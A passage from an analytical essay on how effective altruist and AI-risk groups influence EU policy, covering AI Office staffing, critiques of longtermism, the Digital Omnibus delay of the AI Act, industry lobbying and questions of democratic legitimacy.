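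The insiders claim that the impact of working in government is often "entirely counterfactual" compared with that of a job at an effective altruist organisation. They mean that whoever would otherwise have got the government job would probably have had very different values and would not have focused on doing the most good.

One reader objected that the Commission's health and environment departments had employed idealistic people for decades. An insider replied that such officials are often content with any job that helps their cause, even though some policy topics within a cause could easily matter 100 times as much as others. This distinction is fair, but it mainly concerns which job someone chooses. Two officials who both want to prevent epidemics may do much the same work in the same unit.

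The claim is also hard to reconcile with Bertuzzi's. If many of the safety unit's officials have links to effective altruism, a new recruit with such links has probably taken a post that someone similar would have filled. But the unit has struggled to fill its posts. It can hire only EU citizens, its pay is far below what AI companies offer, and applicants wait for months. Transformer reported that at least two of the AI Office's staff had left for the UK institute by autumn 2025. If a post would otherwise stay empty, hiring a good recruit makes a large difference whatever the recruit's views.

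An official has to get a draft past the head of unit, a director, the director-general, the commissioner's cabinet and the other departments. These checks work best on expensive or controversial proposals. Managers are less likely to have an opinion on details such as the minimum length of DNA a company must screen, so the insiders are probably right that junior officials have the most freedom over technical details. In enforcement, an official can write sharper questions for a developer, but only the Commission itself can impose a fine.

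The staff rules set a further limit. Officials must act solely in the EU's interest, may not take instructions from any outside organisation, and must stay out of cases in which a personal interest could impair their independence. They can still believe that extinction is the most important problem in the world and argue for more work on it. But a former fellow who takes a job at the AI Office can't act as the fellowship's representative there. (Whether ties like these amount to a conflict of interest is a separate question.)

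Permanent officials are secure enough to press an unpopular argument, since the Commission dismissed only three of its roughly 32,000 staff for malpractice in 2022. Contract staff have to hope for an extension, and one young temporary worker told Batista Cabanas and Heinz that people in that position work overtime to prove themselves. This matters for AI because the quickest way into the AI Office is on the least secure contracts.

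Someone who can get one of the few relevant posts inside the institutions would probably have more influence there than in another position at a think tank. An official sees every draft and can write the wording, whereas The Future Society had to ask for meetings. But a think tank can choose its own subjects, and it can take its case to Parliament or the press when the Commission rejects it. Insiders and outside groups also depend on each other, as Kai Zenner's dealings with the Future of Life Institute showed.

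### A reform that never appeared

Politicians can also undo years of work by both insiders and lobbyists. In 2023 the Commission was preparing a large reform of farm animal welfare that would have banned cages for around 300 million animals, ended routine mutilations of perhaps 500 million a year, and reduced overcrowding among some 11 billion chickens. A petition with 1.4 million signatures had already led the Commission to promise a ban on cages. But the Commission dropped most of the reform at a late stage, before formally proposing it.

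The insiders say that the Commission left the cage ban out of its work programme after massive farmers' protests in Brussels. The best-known tractor protests there came in early 2024, after that decision, so earlier pressure from farming groups and worries about food prices are a better explanation. In either case, the decision was political, and the insiders accept that it is an exception to their claim about officials' discretion. They suggest that senior officials still had considerable freedom in responding to the pressure, though that would not have helped a junior official who had worked on the plans.

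Some of the work may still be useful, because the Commission has been considering a narrower reform that includes a cage ban. The insiders were unsure whether it would propose even that before its term ends in 2029. Campaigners are much freer than the officials who wrote the plans to publicly press the Commission to keep its promise.

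## Is this influence legitimate, and does it crowd out other concerns?

Critics of risk-focused groups say that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, that it suits the big AI companies, and that a small network with a few rich donors lacks democratic standing. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Extinction and present harms

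A month after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, published an attack on longtermism as a guide to policy. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) argues that longtermists would rather discuss a hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals, employers and public authorities use today.

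CEPS mainly objects to longtermists' method. Policymakers normally compare a measure with what would happen without it, and they discount distant effects, partly because those effects may never happen. CEPS argues that longtermists set the discount rate at zero, so the survival of future people, who outnumber us, becomes the only goal and cannot be weighed against education, jobs or healthy ecosystems. CEPS adds that even someone who cares only about survival should count the ways AI could help against pandemics and climate change.

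Discounting matters much less if the danger is close. At the Commission's 3% rate, a loss ten years from now counts for about 74% of the same loss today (1 ÷ 1.03^10). Many people who fear advanced AI expect the danger within a decade or two, so an official could discount as usual and still share their fear. Longtermist philosophers mostly accept discounting for the chance that something never happens, but they reject counting people's wellbeing for less because they live later.

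CEPS's charge of an "exclusive focus" on superintelligence doesn't fit the groups in Brussels, which also work on epidemics and climate interventions. It doesn't fit effective altruism as a whole either, since global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years, according to Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, as reported by Khaleej Times. CEPS was also wrong that the Future of Life Institute wanted "the opposite of an AI Act". The institute had spent two years asking for a stricter one.

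AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes a more careful case. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously and accept that safety research and work on present harms could in theory inform each other. They think the longtermists' arithmetic prevents it. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future, and that a policy makes extinction less likely by one in a million:

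1 trillion lives × 1/1,000,000 = 1 million expected lives

Hardly any anti-discrimination law could match that, even if the one-in-a-million figure was a guess. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are personal judgements, even when a survey combines many experts' estimates, and that a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh someone's basic rights. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. Human rights violations could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but longtermists pay far less attention to this possibility. Loi and colleagues admit that empirical research is needed to show how common this bias is.

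This is a good argument against deciding every question by expected value, but it doesn't show that anyone in Brussels has done so. The Future of Life Institute justified its amendments by pointing to present harms, and an official can support incident reporting without any view about a trillion future people.

Rights groups and risk-focused groups have sometimes asked for the same things. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and Corporate Europe Observatory signed a letter from the campaign network Avaaz. The signatories wanted mandatory fundamental rights assessments for all high-risk public and private uses. They also opposed relying on voluntary codes for general-purpose models. The final Act requires the assessments mainly from public bodies and providers of public services, plus some banks and insurers, so the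 coalition got part of what it wanted on rights, as it did on advanced models.

In July 2025 The Future Society signed 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) alongside AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, BEUC and many others. The Commission reopened the Act four months later.

### Who delayed the high-risk rules?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council finally approved on 29 June 2026, changed some of the Act's dates and left others alone.

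| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | August 2026 |

The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery to separate product rules, cut the information some companies must enter in a public database, and reduced paperwork for firms with up to 750 employees. It added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

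Officials could investigate systemic risks on schedule, while people whom recruitment software treats unfairly had to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Although this looks like the crowding out that critics had feared, the evidence points to other causes.

The official reason was that the high-risk rules weren't ready to apply. Niestadt describes missing standards, guidance and compliance tools, and delays in appointing national authorities. The rules on general-purpose models had neither problem, because the Commission enforces them itself and the Code of Practice was finished.

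Companies had also been asking for a delay. The lobby association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the lobby papers. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards came out. The Commission proposed six months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

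CCIA, a lobby whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, then asked for those deadlines to become fixed dates, and they did. This is weak evidence of CCIA's influence, because it had taken both dates from the Commission's proposal. The earlier demands for a delay are better evidence, and the industry had plenty of opportunity to press them. In *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, von Eynern and Schnock report that technology lobbyists met Commission representatives about once a day in the first half of 2025, and Members of Parliament almost twice a day.

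Late standards and industry pressure partly overlap as explanations for postponing the law. The July 2025 letter blamed companies for most of the delay in writing the standards, a delay that companies then used as a reason to postpone the law. Companies dominate the standards committee, so they are responsible for much of its pace. But that doesn't prove they slowed it on purpose, since these committees need broad agreement and are often slow.

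The best evidence against crowding out is that the Commission was also loosening rules in areas where extinction risk from AI was not part of the debate. By the time the Council approved the change, the Commission had proposed ten simplification packages, on subjects including sustainability, agriculture, chemicals and cars, according to the Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. National leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, after two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness.

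A later joint paper that AlgorithmWatch helped produce supports this explanation. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), coordinated by the digital rights network EDRi, blames the Commission, industry, the German government and sympathetic Members of Parliament for the rollback.

In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models as well as the high-risk rules, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission refused a general pause at that stage. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply that August, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* notes, so it was too late to postpone them by the time of the Omnibus. They also affected far fewer European companies than the high-risk rules did. Risk-focused groups may have helped to protect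 the general-purpose rules, but pausing those rules too would not have made the high-risk rules apply any sooner.

An earlier weakening of the high-risk rules doesn't fit the crowding-out theory either. The Act lets a company decide for itself that a system used in a high-risk area is not high-risk, which EDRi calls a "huge victory" for industry lobbyists. The Council already wanted such an exemption in December 2022, several months before the open letters about extinction.

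The evidence of crowding out is stronger in how the EU supervises advanced models. The Code of Practice kept loss of control on its main list of risks and dropped discrimination, though Google and Microsoft had asked for discrimination to be dropped. Discrimination and other risks to society got at most about a quarter of the money in the Commission's tender for outside experts. Some of this imbalance is justified because national authorities will handle most discrimination cases under the Act, but many governments were late in appointing those authorities.

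Risk-focused groups may also put less effort into rules that don't concern advanced models. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter* of spring 2026, about 40 groups demanded the rejection of the whole Omnibus proposal. The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute didn't sign. This is weak evidence that they put in less effort, because BEUC didn't sign either, though it had publicly opposed the Omnibus.

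### Do the big AI companies benefit?

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the AI industry has improved on the tobacco industry's methods. At a 1953 meeting in New York, American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he says, instead advertise a danger that doesn't exist yet.

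In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Warnings about the end of civilisation made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a pause that March paused their own work. When von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning that September, she praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later. He doubts the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely saw how useful the story was.

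Loi and colleagues add that a company gives up little by worrying about extinction, because its profits continue if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. According to von Eynern and Schnock, the researcher Rainer Mühlhoff similarly argues that promises of limitless innovation and predictions of doom both hide how much power the technology companies have.

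If the aim was to avoid binding rules, the strategy failed in the EU. Three months after the call for a pause, Parliament voted for rules on both high-risk uses and foundation models, and the final Act contains both sets of rules. American and European developers fought the rules on general-purpose models throughout the negotiations, and Meta later asked the Commission to pause the whole Act. Euronews reported that CCIA complained that the Omnibus had not raised the computing threshold for systemic risk. A higher threshold would exempt more models from the safety duties.

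Large firms sometimes welcome regulation because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, but here the heaviest duties fall on the large firms. Risk-focused groups have since called for full enforcement of those duties, which would be strange if they were trying to benefit those firms.

Kayser-Bril's argument better explains which rules companies dislike least, since they resisted the Code's safety chapter much less than its copyright chapter. A regulator that measured its success by companies' cooperation could easily spend too much time on safety testing and too little on copyright or discrimination.

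### Who gave them the right?

Loi and colleagues also object to the way effective altruist ideas, staff and money enter politics. In their main example, which is American, Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow in 2022 with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows access, but they don't identify anything the fellow changed.

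The objection that these groups are unaccountable applies in Europe too. Hardly any of the risk-focused groups have a mass membership, and the future people some of them speak for can't correct or dismiss them. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can told AFP that it was good for effective altruism to have no leader, but without one, nobody can answer for the movement as a whole.

The groups can reply that they only give advice and that elected politicians passed the AI Act. Officials need the expertise, as Kai Zenner's praise for the Future of Life Institute suggests. Rich donors also support the other side. EDRi has long received grants from two organisations founded by billionaires, George Soros's Open Society Foundations and Pierre Omidyar's Luminate. But EDRi and BEUC have a better claim to represent someone than most think tanks do, because their member organisations can vote out their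 boards. Technology companies answer to their shareholders, most of whom live outside the EU.

EU rules don't require lobbyists to represent anyone. They rely on disclosure and on keeping officials and advisers independent, with some gaps.

| Rules | What they require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Register | Companies declare lobbying costs; non-commercial groups declare their budgets and any donor who supplies more than a tenth | Nothing shows how much one donor gives to several groups |
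| Parliament's code of conduct | Members declare staff or money that outsiders provide for their political work | A former fellow whom a Member hires normally doesn't appear |
| Staff rules | Candidates for Commission jobs declare conflicts of interest | The Commission doesn't publish most declarations |
| Scientific panel | Members publish their interests and stay independent of AI providers | Members can have ties to advocacy groups |
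| Procurement | The Commission can reject bidders with conflicting interests | The public rarely learns how it judged them |

A European version of the Heinrich case would therefore be partly visible, because the Member would have to declare a fellow paid by a foundation. The rules are less useful against overlapping roles. SaferAI and GovAI both do paid work for the AI Office, while SaferAI also campaigns and GovAI has a researcher on the scientific panel. These roles aren't secret or necessarily improper, but they deserve the same scrutiny as those of the Code's outside contractors, which included the Centre for European Policy Studies.

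Industry does worse on some of these tests. No one has to disclose meetings with the Council's national diplomats, which mattered a great deal when France and Germany argued on behalf of their AI companies. The Omnibus also had weaker democratic credentials than the Act it changed. The Commission considered the changes technical, so it wrote no separate impact assessment, and it held what Niestadt calls "quite brief" consultations. EDRi complains that officials relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and made no proper use of the Act's advisory forum, which had no members yet when the proposal came out.

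The objection about democratic standing is weak when a group openly asks Members to change a law, since voters can remove those Members. It is much stronger when a few unelected specialists draft a code, advise on enforcement and design the tests. A good remedy would be for the Commission to publish the main funders and other EU work of every outside drafter, panel member and contractor, whether the funders are foundations or companies such as Microsoft.

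### The American attacks

In autumn 2026 effective altruism came under attack in Washington. Khaleej Times reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organisations tied to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher AI regulation.

It is unclear whether this has had any effect in Brussels. Suspicion of the movement there predates the memo. Politico examined the movement's links to the Future of Life Institute in 2022, and Bertuzzi's article on the AI Office appeared months before the memo. The Commission kept consulting its scientific panel that autumn, and The Future Society kept campaigning for full enforcement. Some officials may have become more wary of meeting groups with the label, and others may have become more sympathetic to anyone the White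 House disliked, but public registers would not record either reaction.
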